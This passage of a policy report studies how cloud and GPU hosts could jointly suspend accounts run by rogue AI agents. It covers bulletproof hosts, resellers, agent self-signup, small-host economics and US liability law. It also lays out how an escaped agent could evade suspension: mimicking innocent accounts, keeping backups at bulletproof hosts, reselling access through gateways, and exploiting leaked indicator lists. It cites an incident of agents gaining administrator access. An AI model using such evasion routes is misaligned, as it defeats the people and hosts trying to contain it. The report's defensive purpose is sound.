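Pausing a machine can preserve evidence that switching it off would destroy. For example, the key to an encrypted disk may exist only in memory. Some GPU hosts rent out whole physical servers, which they can't pause. They could disconnect a server from the network first and decide later how to collect the evidence, though a script on the server might detect the lost connection and erase the files.

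Hosts could adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but for joint suspensions it should apply only to strong matches, such as a shared login key. A host whose only match is a shared network address should take no action at the start time unless its own staff have found more evidence.

Coordinating a joint suspension takes staff. The Rendon Group's study recommended that a volunteer effort hire two or three people to track tasks, and that it keep clear records of decisions from the start. It also recommended a formal way to alert government, because personal contacts weren't reliable enough.

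### False reports and leaks

A system that can disable accounts at ten hosts within a minute would be attractive to anyone who wanted to take a competitor offline. An agent could also make its accounts harder to find by giving them the features of innocent ones. For example, if it used an unmodified start-up script from a popular program, the script's hash would match thousands of ordinary customers, and the hosts would have to stop using that hash as an indicator.

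Checking who sent a report isn't enough. In an experiment on infected websites, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* compared notices from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed notices led to more cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation made a difference. Recipients may therefore act on a forgery if it is detailed enough, and an AI agent could write a convincing one.

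A scheme could accept reports only from members, but an attacker who broke into one member could still send reports in its name. Before any joint hold, a second person at the reporting host should confirm the report through another channel, such as a phone call to a number the others already have. Hosts should also count how many accounts an indicator matches before acting on it. An indicator that supposedly belongs to one agent but matches 5,000 long-standing customers is faulty, whether or not anyone meant harm.

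The list of indicators could also leak. An agent that obtained it would know which accounts the hosts had found and could abandon them before the start time. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access inside the company in July 2026 and might have been able to read a list kept there. Members that develop AI should therefore keep the list, and any discussion of the start time, on systems that their own agents can't use. The Conficker group's members recommended keeping shared data with a trusted neutral party and agreeing at an early stage on rules for its use, with some way to check that people followed them.

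Sharing hashes instead of the original data offers limited protection. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone who obtained a list of ordinary hashes could hash every possible address and find the matches. *The Phish-Market Protocol* (2010) proposed a better cryptographic method that would let competing phishing-removal companies share attack data securely. A similar method could let a host learn about its own matches without seeing the whole list, though the host would still have to protect what it learned.

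### When the customer is innocent

Some holds will be mistakes, and hosts should plan for them as a normal part of the procedure. In the earlier calculation, hosts wrongly suspended about 10 customers when their two clues were independent, and 500 when the clues often matched the same people.

How long a hold lasts can matter more than how many customers it affects. If hosts wrongly suspend 500 customers and release them after six hours, those customers lose 3,000 hours of service in total. If hosts wrongly suspend only 10 customers but make them wait three weeks for an appeal, as some Google Cloud customers did in 2026, the total is 5,040 hours. A scheme with quick reviews could therefore do less damage than one with better clues but slow appeals.

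The harm from a hold depends on the customer as well as the total hours offline. Six hours might barely affect a student's project but could endanger patients if the customer runs software for a hospital. Careful customers often keep a spare copy of their service with a second host, but a joint hold could take down both. Before the start time, hosts could compare their matches to find customers who would lose both copies, and have a staff member review them before any hold.

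Providers could also pause only part of an account. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. A host could pause only the machine that matched and leave a customer's website running. That would suit a hijacked account, but it would be a poor choice if the agent had opened the account itself, because any machine left running might hold the agent's backup.

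## Where do suspended customers go, and would small hosts join?

Nobody has documented a rogue AI agent moving to a new host after a suspension, so the best evidence on such moves comes from criminals who rent servers. They usually find another host, but they can lose weeks or months of business because of the move.

### McColo and the spam that came back

In 2008, a Californian hosting company called McColo rented servers to people who ran several major botnets. They used these servers to control hijacked computers around the world that sent spam. Complaints to McColo achieved little. The Washington Post then showed its findings to the two network companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help*).

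Attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60% after McColo was shut down, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to a different network, Telia. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but the hijacked computers had already started sending spam again. One reseller, apparently unaware of the shutdown, was enough to undo it for a while.

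*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level. If it rose steadily after those two weeks, the shutdown prevented about as much spam as the world normally received in six weeks. That is a good result for persuading two companies, but the spammers adapted. Google's researchers thought the spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid attention. Many of the botnet controllers at McColo had moved there from Atrivo, a host that had gone offline shortly before, and some were now moving to Russia.

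Clayton also found that blocklists became less useful after the shutdown. At the British internet provider he studied, the spam they caught fell by more than total spam, so the remaining spam was harder to catch with blocklists. A joint suspension could have a similar effect if it removed the agents that are easiest to identify from shared indicators and left the others running.

People who lose their servers repeatedly also get better at recovering. Police seized the domains of many "booters", sites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline, in December 2022 and again in May 2023. Some operators gave up, but many quickly returned, and a few had spare domains ready. Booters came back online faster after the second seizure, probably because their operators were better prepared, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Providers' first joint suspension of a rogue agent will probably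 work better than later ones.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts welcome customers whom other hosts have removed. Bulletproof hosts promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*).

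In June 2026, police and Microsoft took down servers used by StealC, a program that steals passwords. Its operators hopped to Virtualine and rebuilt their network there, and in November police had to dismantle more than 100 further servers (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Police made no arrests in the November operation, so the operators may be able to rebuild again.

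A bulletproof host can rent machines from an ordinary host and rent them out again under another name, so it doesn't need its own data centre. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found offshore resellers that claimed to use the infrastructure of large mainstream hosts. The ordinary host then sees only the reseller's payment details, so a search for an agent's payment token would find nothing. The reseller knows who the customer is but usually can't see what the machine is doing. The ordinary host could suspend the reseller's whole account, but that would also affect all the reseller's honest customers.

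An agent could quite easily keep a backup or a monitoring script with a bulletproof host, since both need only an ordinary server. Running a large model there would be harder, because these hosts mostly seem to offer ordinary servers and ways to hide a connection. Losing its accounts at the main GPU hosts would therefore still limit what the agent could do.

### New names for Stark and Aeza

Hosts themselves can avoid restrictions by changing their names. On 20 May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a UK-registered host, for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks. Stark had started moving its Russian network addresses to a new company in April, according to *One Step Ahead*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future. News of the planned sanctions leaked on 8 May. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announced that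 it had become THE.Hosting. Many of the addresses then moved to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.

GreyNoise, which monitors hostile internet traffic, saw the malicious activity move from PQ.Hosting's network to WorkTitans' between August and November. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective, partly because the EU had not sanctioned PQ.Hosting itself. The EU had also left out MIRhosting, a Dutch company that KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) described as the other main part of Stark's network.

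A year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators seized 800 servers and arrested the owner of WorkTitans and the founder of MIRhosting on suspicion of violating the sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*. MIRhosting's founder denied wrongdoing.

Aeza, a Russian host, moved even faster. The United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. Recorded Future (2025) found that within 24 hours, Aeza began transferring its US addresses to a Serbian company registered hours after the announcement. By 4 July, some of the addresses had moved again, to a British company called Hypercore. The US and UK governments didn't sanction Hypercore until November, according to Willkie (2025).

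Recorded Future found the same email address in registry records for PQ.Hosting, UFO Hosting (the company that received Stark's Russian IP addresses) and THE.Hosting. A list of company names would miss this connection, so providers that share indicators about a bad reseller should also include its contact details and IP address ranges.

Seizing a host's servers can also reveal who its customers are. In October 2026, Dutch police seized dozens of servers from an unnamed bulletproof host and obtained information on more than 3,000 of its customers, according to *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Private companies that only cut off such a host would learn much less about the agents that had rented machines from it.

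### Buying access through somebody else's accounts

A suspended agent that depends on a vendor's model could regain access through a reseller, without opening a new account. In July 2026, the identity company Okta described a gray market that sells access to frontier models at a discount. One seller offered Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price. It collected AWS accounts that came with free credit, often $100 each, and sent each customer's requests through one of them. It had 881 users, paid in cryptocurrency, and hid its main website behind Cloudflare. Another seller seemed to use credit that Google Cloud gives to start-ups.

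Some sellers connect to several vendors through a gateway, a program that can pass requests to a different model or account. If a vendor suspends one account, the gateway can use another, and the customer may barely notice. An agent that bought access this way could keep moving between vendors without opening any accounts itself. The vendor would see the agent's text mixed with that of other customers in the seller's account. To cut the agent off, vendors would have to find all of the seller's accounts, perhaps by looking for patterns in how the seller signed up for them.

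Okta told Cloudflare and Anthropic what it had found. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the seller's main site, but by 16 July it had declined to act on a second domain that handled the requests. Okta also told AWS and Google Cloud about the abuse of their credits. So at least four companies had some part in stopping this kind of resale, and an outside researcher had to contact each separately.

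### Agents that open their own accounts

Legitimate services are also making it easier for agents to open accounts. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains and start paid subscriptions for their users. It designed the system with the payments company Stripe:

1. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and chooses one.
2. Stripe confirms who the user is. If that person has no account with Cloudflare, Cloudflare creates one and gives the agent a key to use it.
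3. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider.

A human still has to log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a way to pay. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had no comparable service in May 2026, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026). But Banna reported in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that the Stripe Projects catalogue grew from 32 providers at the end of April to 49 in June.

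The spending limit wouldn't necessarily stop a rogue agent. At $1 to $2 an hour, $100 would rent an A100 GPU for 50 to 100 hours, if a provider in the catalogue offered one. The agent could then do the same at the next provider. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* argues that the limit protects one customer's budget but doesn't stop someone who uses stolen cards or many small agents. MailChannels sells protection against email abuse, so it benefits from this worry, but the objection seems right.

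The new system could also give providers a shared identifier, which payment tokens often don't provide. Under the terms that Stripe (2026) published in March, the system can give each provider the user's name, email address, Stripe account identifier and payment token. Two hosts that received the same Stripe identifier could easily match the accounts. Stripe can also end someone's access to the whole system, which would stop an agent from opening further accounts through it. But an agent that had taken over a developer's computer could still open accounts in the developer's name.

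### A small host's calculation

An agent may find it easiest to move to small hosts that don't object to joint suspension but can't easily afford it. Many neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, may lack the experienced security teams of the largest clouds, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). Customers short of computing power may also care more about getting it quickly than about security.

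Suppose a small host owns 500 GPUs, rents them out at $2 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time. Its revenue is about $6 million a year. These illustrative figures show what it might gain or lose by joining:

| Effect of joining | Assumption | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One more person to check matches, with pay for being on call | −$150,000 |
| Lost rent | Five paying agents would each have kept eight GPUs for another month | −$60,000 |
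| False matches | Four innocent customers leave, each worth $10,000 a year | −$40,000 |
| Fraud and chargebacks | These cost $210,000 a year, and shared warnings prevent a third | +$70,000 |
| **Total** | | **−$180,000** |

A chargeback happens when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the host. Fraud can be a serious problem for companies that sell computing power. Stripe (2026) reports that one in six attempted sign-ups at the AI services that use it comes from a bad actor. Stripe had a reason to stress the problem because it was announcing a product to stop such sign-ups, but it also has unusually good data.

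On these figures, the host would join only if membership protected it from a larger loss. Being cut off for a month by a payment company or network provider would cost it about $500,000, so membership would have to reduce the yearly chance of that by 36 percentage points to be worth $180,000. Probably few hosts face a risk that large. If GPUs were so scarce that another customer immediately rented any that became free, the host would lose no rent, and the required reduction would fall to 24 points.

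The table leaves out two costs that are hard to estimate. A customer might sue the host over a wrongful suspension, and a small company would struggle more than Amazon to pay for lawyers. Larger rivals might also learn about the host's customers from its questions and take them, as some banks feared under section 314(b). A neutral organisation could reduce this risk by comparing the indicators itself.

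### Why one host might stay out

Even when joint suspension would help everyone, each host has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call the free-rider problem. Most of the benefit of stopping an agent goes to the people it would have attacked and the other hosts it would have used. A host that stays out still benefits from the members' work without contributing to it.

Displaced customers make the problem worse because a host gains more by staying out as more of the others join. Suppose there are 20 hosts like the one above, each would remove five paying agents a year if it joined, and each removed agent stays with its next host for a month. If only one host joins, its five agents move to the other 19, which earn about $3,000 more each on average. If 19 join, all 95 agents they remove can go to the last host, which has enough idle GPUs for them and earns an extra $1.1 million,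 or 18% of its normal revenue.

The actual reward would be smaller, because some of these agents would pay with stolen cards and others would give up or use hijacked accounts. The last host would also be easy to find, since so much abuse would come from one place. But it could do damage without attracting many agents. In the earlier model, an agent population could keep growing if just over 2.5% of its new accounts were at hosts outside the scheme.

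Something like this seems to have happened among network companies. Recorded Future suspected more than a dozen hosts of enabling attacks and linked them to aurologic, a German company that connects them to the internet. When the British company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza in 2024, Aeza turned to aurologic. Recorded Future couldn't confirm why so many of these hosts used aurologic, but suggested that its policy of neutrality and a low risk of enforcement attracted them. Aurologic's chief executive replied that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer, that there was little abuse, and that aurologic followed German law.

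### What might persuade hosts to join?

Small hosts that want to help mostly need the work to cost less. If a shared service checked matches for $30,000 a year instead of $150,000, the host in the example would lose only $60,000 by joining. If GPUs were also scarce, the host would break even. Payment companies already sell something similar. Stripe's fraud product uses signals from its whole network and blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in one month for eight AI companies. But a shared service wouldn't change the behavior of a host that wanted the displaced customers.

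Network companies can put much more pressure on such a host because it can't operate without them. The McColo shutdown took effect at once, and Spamhaus's escalation works similarly. But both also harm the host's innocent customers, and Aeza's move from DataCamp to aurologic shows that a host can avoid the pressure if another network accepts it. So network companies would have to act together, and would face the same free-rider problem as the hosts.

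Payment companies could refuse to serve hosts that ignore credible warnings. That would threaten most small hosts, but not those that rely on cryptocurrency payments. It would also give a few payment companies great power over who can rent out computers, so they would need clear rules and a way for hosts to appeal.

Governments and large AI companies could agree to buy computing power only from members. This would probably persuade neoclouds that depend on a few large contracts to join. It would have little effect on a host that serves hobbyists and small start-ups, and a suspended agent might move to that kind of host.

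Sanctions suit hosts that knowingly serve attackers, but would be excessive for a small company that was slow to answer its email. The Stark and Aeza cases suggest that governments should sanction parent companies and affiliates at the same time and watch for new names from the first day. Recorded Future also recommends that several countries act together, because a host can move its business to a country that hasn't imposed the sanctions.

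It probably makes sense to start with a cheap shared service and purchasing rules, and to reserve network and payment pressure for hosts that repeatedly refuse to act. A host that is just short of staff would then get help before it faced a threat. None of these measures would make every host join, so governments might also consider a legal duty.

### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

The United States has come close to requiring cloud hosts to verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to impose this requirement in January 2021, and the department published a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would require each US host and its foreign resellers to set up a Customer Identification Program and keep records about those customers.

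The proposal would let the department exempt a host that ran a good program for deterring abuse. The department would base its decision partly on whether the host had joined a consortium to share data and detect malicious activity while protecting customers' privacy. The consortium would also offer tools and expertise to smaller hosts. The exemption would not cover the proposal's separate rules about foreigners training AI models.

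This could largely solve the free-rider problem among US hosts, because those that stayed out would have to pay for identity checks. In the earlier example, the small host would save money by joining if membership was enough to earn the exemption and the checks would have cost it more than $180,000 a year.

Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, strongly favour the exemption over the identity checks. They argue that checking a customer once, at sign-up, costs a lot and does little, and that hosts should watch for abuse throughout an account's life. Their conclusion suits Microsoft, which partly funded the work, and the cloud companies that made up most of their working group. But sign-up checks would indeed miss hijacked accounts, and AI-generated documents and video are making the checks easier to pass.

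One member of the working group said that attackers were spreading their work over several clouds, and that the member's company could see some malicious activity on a competitor's platform but could do nothing about it. Joint suspension is meant to solve this problem. Kelly and Saade recommend starting with US hosts of all sizes and later adding reputable foreign ones. They would connect the hosts' abuse teams so they can exchange urgent warnings, but would not make government agencies permanent members, partly to avoid the appearance of a surveillance program.

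Kelly and Saade also warn that hosts may choose the identity checks anyway, because a host that spent a year building a program to deter abuse could still fail to get the exemption, or lose it later. They therefore want the department to give hosts time to apply before the identity rules take effect, and a fair process before it withdraws an exemption. Small hosts would need these protections most, since they could least afford to pay for both an abuse program and identity checks.

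The rule was still a proposal in February 2025, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI training rules but left his own 2021 order in place. Even if the department finished the rule, its identity checks would cover only foreign customers, and an agent could claim to be American. Hosts based outside the United States would have no duty to join unless they resold a US company's services.

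## Who can be sued when a shared indicator is wrong?

Suppose that Birch, in the earlier example, had suspended the software company whose backup server the rogue agent was using. The company did nothing wrong and wants compensation for its lost work. It could sue Birch, which closed the account, or Alder, which sent the warning. If a clearing house had passed the warning between them, it could sue that too. Under US law, the likely claims differ:

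| Act | Possible defendant | Likely claim | What the customer would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the account | Alder | Defamation, or interference with the customer's business | Alder carelessly told others something false and damaging, or deliberately and wrongly disrupted the customer's contract |
| Passing the report on | The clearing house | The same | The clearing house repeated the false statement or helped cause the disruption |
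| Suspending the account | Birch | Breach of contract | Birch's terms did not allow the suspension |

Alder can reduce its risk by reporting what it saw and not what it concluded. If Birch suspended the wrong customer, Alder's statement that a machine guessing passwords had sent backups to a certain server would still be true, while a statement that the server's owner was a rogue agent would be false and could well be defamatory. Many US states also protect statements made in good faith between people with a common interest, which two hosts facing the same attacker would probably have.

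Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. But a clearing house could rely on section 230(c)(1) of the US Communications Act, which Goldman describes in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* as nearly absolute immunity for content that third parties put online. The immunity would probably cover a member's report that the clearing house forwarded unchanged, but not a risk score it added itself.

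### How $11.7 million became $3

In 2006, an Illinois email marketing company called e360 Insight sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. The company claimed defamation and interference with its existing contracts and future business, according to the Seventh Circuit's final appeal ruling, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). Spamhaus had only published its list and blocked no email itself, so the case concerned reporting, not suspension.

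Spamhaus, which is based in the UK, first objected that the American court had no jurisdiction over it. It then withdrew its answer and stopped defending the case, so e360 won by default. The court accepted a sworn statement by e360's owner, David Linhardt, about the company's losses. According to *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, a later ruling by the trial court, he claimed $9,250,000 for work lost from prospective customers and another $2,465,000, which the court added up to $11,715,000.

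Spamhaus then decided to contest the case after all. In 2007 the appeals court held that Spamhaus had given up its objection to jurisdiction, and upheld the default. But the court cancelled the damages and an injunction because Linhardt's statement alone was not enough evidence (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007).

e360 now only had to give a reasonable estimate of its losses, but it repeatedly failed to cooperate. Linhardt missed his depositions, and the company gave unresponsive answers to written questions. When it finally amended its answers, it named 16 new witnesses and raised its claim to about $135 million. The trial court excluded all 16 and refused to consider any losses above the original $11.7 million.

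That left Linhardt as the only witness on damages. He cut his estimate to $122 million the week before the trial, and e360 asked for $30 million in its closing argument. The judge didn't find Linhardt credible, partly because e360's profits over its five years in business were only a fraction of what he was claiming. Balasubramani's *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* reports that Judge Richard Posner called the case "totally irresponsible litigation" at the appeal hearing.

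The trial judge accepted that e360 had lost three customers because of the listing, who together paid it about $27,000 a month. He awarded one month's payments, plus a dollar for each of the other two claims. In September 2011 the appeals court reduced the award to $3, one dollar for each claim, because the $27,000 was revenue and not profit. e360 had to pay royalties whenever its emails brought in money, and it had not shown how much of the $27,000 it would have kept.

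The case is a weak precedent for anyone who shares indicators, although Spamhaus (2011) called the outcome a victory. Because Spamhaus defaulted, the courts never had to decide whether e360 was a spammer or whether Spamhaus had been careless. They cut the damages sharply because e360 handled its evidence badly.

A suspended cloud customer could easily do better. Suppose a company earns $10,000 a day from a service that runs on rented GPUs. During a suspension it saves $3,000 a day in rent but still has to pay its staff. Its lost profit is $7,000 a day, because only the costs it saves are deducted from the damages. A mistaken six-hour hold would cost it $1,750, and a three-week suspension $147,000. The company could prove most of this with ordinary accounts and invoices.

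### Blocking in good faith

Section 230 also protects companies that block things. In 1995 a New York court held that an online service that filtered some of its users' posts became responsible for any offensive posts it missed. Congress reversed this the next year, because it discouraged companies from filtering at all. Section 230(c)(2) has two parts:

- **Part A** protects a service that voluntarily restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The service must act in good faith.
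- **Part B** protects a company that gives others the technical means to restrict access to such material. It doesn't mention good faith.

Part A seems to suit a host that suspends an account, while Part B seems to suit a clearing house that supplies a list or filter. Courts have mostly applied both parts to spam and unwanted software.

In *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), Zango sued because Kaspersky's security software had classified its program as adware. The Ninth Circuit held that makers of filtering software could have immunity under section 230(c)(2). But Zango had given up the argument that its program was not objectionable, so the court didn't decide how much freedom Kaspersky had to choose what to block. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that without some limit, immunity might cover conduct that Congress "very likely did not intend to immunize", as quoted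 in Cooley's *ninth circuit restricts immunity for filtering objectionable content*.

Holomaxx, another email marketer, sued Microsoft and Yahoo for blocking its messages and lost both cases in a California district court. In the Microsoft case, the court accepted that there are limits to what a company can treat as objectionable, but found Microsoft's objection to the emails reasonable. e360 also sued Comcast, an internet provider, and a court in Illinois likewise treated its marketing emails as objectionable. A host that suspends an account for sending spam or malware therefore has a fairly good case for immunity.

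A competitive motive can remove that immunity. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began blocking Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma claimed that the new criteria were an excuse for taking its customers. In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), two of the three judges held that section 230(c)(2) doesn't protect a company that blocks software in order to harm a competitor. They didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had that motive, but they let the case continue because Enigma had specifically alleged it.

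The third judge, Johnnie Rawlinson, objected that the law contains no exception for competitors, and that only Congress could add one. *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity* (2020) adds that the majority blurred the two parts of the law, of which only Part A requires good faith. Under the majority's reading, a clearing house could lose its protection under Part B if it listed a company in order to harm a rival.

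The case returned to the appeals court in 2023 over whether Malwarebytes had only expressed an opinion. The court held that when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", it is stating something closer to a fact, which a court can test. A dissenting judge thought this sent "a chilling message" to security companies (Eslinger, 2023, *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag*). In June 2024, more than seven years after Enigma sued, the two companies were still in court. Malwarebytes was arguing that it had told users what it meant by "malicious" and "threat" (*Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, 2024). Providers that share indicators should similarly define their labels, so that "suspected rogue agent" has an agreed meaning.

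Competitive motives could easily become an issue for compute providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to AI companies whose models compete with their own. If one of them suspended such a customer on a weak match, the customer could claim that the match was a pretext. The provider would need records showing that it applied the same test to every customer.

None of these cases concerned rented computing power. Section 230(c)(2) protects a company that restricts access to material, such as an email or a downloadable program, but a host that pauses a GPU mainly stops a customer from computing. The host could argue that the agent's code and weights are objectionable material and that the suspension restricts access to them, but a court might find this unconvincing if the agent wasn't attacking anyone. Hosts should therefore treat section 230 only as a possible extra defence.

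### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals more directly with companies that warn one another. It protects the sharing of a "cyber threat indicator". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), this is information necessary to describe or identify things such as scanning for weaknesses, a way of getting past a security control, remote control of a hacked machine, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it.

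A cybersecurity threat is an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The password guessing by the machine that Alder found clearly qualifies, and the backup server's address helps describe the attack.

To share this address under the Act, Alder must follow the rules in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*:

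1. **Purpose.** Alder must be trying to protect an information system or its data.
2. **Personal information.** Before sharing, Alder must remove anything that it knows to be personal information about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It could keep the name on an account that the agent had opened, for example, but should remove the names of the software company's own users. It can check by hand or use software.
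3. **Security.** Both hosts must protect the indicator from unauthorised access.
4. **Restrictions.** Birch must obey any lawful limits that Alder places on the indicator's use. Alder could therefore try to hold Birch to an agreed suspension time by making that a condition of the warning.

In return, Alder gets strong protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing or receiving an indicator if the companies followed the rules. A clearing house would have the same protection. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption, but its limits matter when hosts act together.

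The Act doesn't directly address incorrect indicators. Alder's indicator would have been accurate, since the agent was using the server, and the mistake would have been Birch's. If Alder had mistyped the address and named an unrelated company, that company could argue that the information didn't describe a threat, so the Act didn't protect sharing it.

### Does it cover suspension?

The Act permits more than it protects:

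| Act | Permitted? | Protected from lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring one's own systems for threats | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing or receiving an indicator | Yes | Yes |
| Using a defensive measure on one's own systems | Yes | Not mentioned |

A suspension could count as a defensive measure, an action applied to an information system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. But a host may use defensive measures on its own systems only to protect its own rights or property. If the agent is attacking a hospital, Birch would have to argue that misuse of its machines also harms Birch.

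Without the owner's consent, a defensive measure also can't destroy, make unusable or substantially harm somebody else's systems or data. The customer owns the files on Birch's machine, so a short hold that deletes nothing is much easier to defend than closing the account and wiping the disks.

Even if a suspension qualifies as a defensive measure, the liability protection doesn't mention them. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act also doesn't override contracts or terms of service. If Birch had promised 30 days' notice before any suspension, the software company could still sue it for breaking that promise. The Act would probably protect Alder in this case but not Birch.

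The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning, and it doesn't make a company liable for choosing not to take part. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell Birch to accept Alder's indicators but never suspend anyone because of them.

### An agent that pays its bills

The definition of a threat works well for agents that break into systems, as happened in July 2026. It would probably also cover an agent that got past its developer's security to escape but attacked no one afterward, because information about its new accounts helps describe the escape.

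Suppose somebody starts an agent on a public model and loses control of it. The agent does honest freelance work and uses its earnings to rent a GPU. It is rogue, but it hasn't entered any system without permission. Alder could point out that the law covers actions that "may result" in an attack, and that an uncontrolled agent might attack someone later. But on that reading, renting a GPU to almost any capable agent could count as a threat.

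The agent may have broken Alder's terms by signing up under a false name, but the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A contract for business GPUs may not be a consumer contract, but using the false name would still have to threaten a computer system or its data. So the agent's payment token probably isn't a cyber threat indicator, and Alder would be sharing it without the Act's protection.

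Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data. He thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he told Roll Call that Congress should update them (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Congress could add escaped agents to the definitions at the same time.

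### A law that keeps expiring

The Act originally ran until 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse then and has since renewed it only for short periods. According to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), a stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that this deadline still stood.

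A longer renewal has support from both parties. The dispute is mostly over an amendment by Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul won't support a longer renewal without it. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act to 2035 and blames Paul for blocking them.

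The annual defence bill could also extend the information sharing law. The House version includes a ten-year extension but the Senate version doesn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. They argued that AI systems now exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need legal certainty to share information in time.

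If the Act lapses again, it will still protect sharing done before it expired. Companies that share during the gap would risk liability unless Congress later made the protection retroactive, as one of Peters's bills would have done for the 2025 lapse. Hosts should therefore record exactly when they share each indicator.

Daniel has seen little change in how much companies share, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged people from starting new organisations. A joint suspension scheme would be a new organisation, and its members would need confidence that the protection will last.

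### What contracts can do

Hosts don't need to wait for Congress to reduce the risk from suspensions, since the most likely claim against them is breach of contract and they usually write the contract. Birch's terms could say that it may:

- share specified account data with other providers when it suspects abuse;
- place a temporary hold because of another provider's warning, without telling the customer first;
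- keep the account suspended only if its own staff find enough evidence;
- limit its damages for an honest mistake.

A limit on damages matters mostly for long suspensions. If Birch capped damages at one month's rent, the company in the earlier calculation could recover $90,000 for three weeks offline instead of $147,000. The cap would make no difference for a six-hour hold. Large customers may refuse such terms, and courts often won't enforce a limit when the company relying on it has acted dishonestly or with extreme carelessness.

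Alder has a harder problem because it has no contract with Birch's customers. Birch's terms could name the other members of the scheme and extend the limit on damages to them. The members' own agreement could then settle who pays. For example, Alder might have to reimburse Birch if Alder sent an unchecked report, while Birch would bear the cost if it ignored evidence in its own records. Neither the terms nor the agreement would bind an outsider, such as a hospital that lost a service because Birch had suspended the hospital's supplier.

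### Should hosts have full immunity?

Hosts could reasonably ask Congress to protect suspensions as well as sharing. The e360 case took five years and ended with an award of $3, and a small GPU firm might not survive a lawsuit that long even if it won. If the law protects a host that ignores a warning but not one that acts on it, many hosts will delay suspending accounts.

But a wrongly suspended customer has few ways to challenge the suspension other than suing. It may not know which indicator matched or who supplied it, and a lawsuit can force the companies to reveal this. Immunity would also give the companies less reason to be careful, because the customer suffers most of the harm from a mistake. In *Zango*, Judge Fisher worried that a company could block others "merely at its malicious whim". Joint suspension would make such abuse far more damaging.

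A conditional safe harbour seems better than full immunity. It could protect honest reports that include their evidence, and account suspensions that end within a day unless the host's own staff justify a longer one. A host would lose the protection if it knew a report was false, ignored a correction or used the scheme against a competitor.

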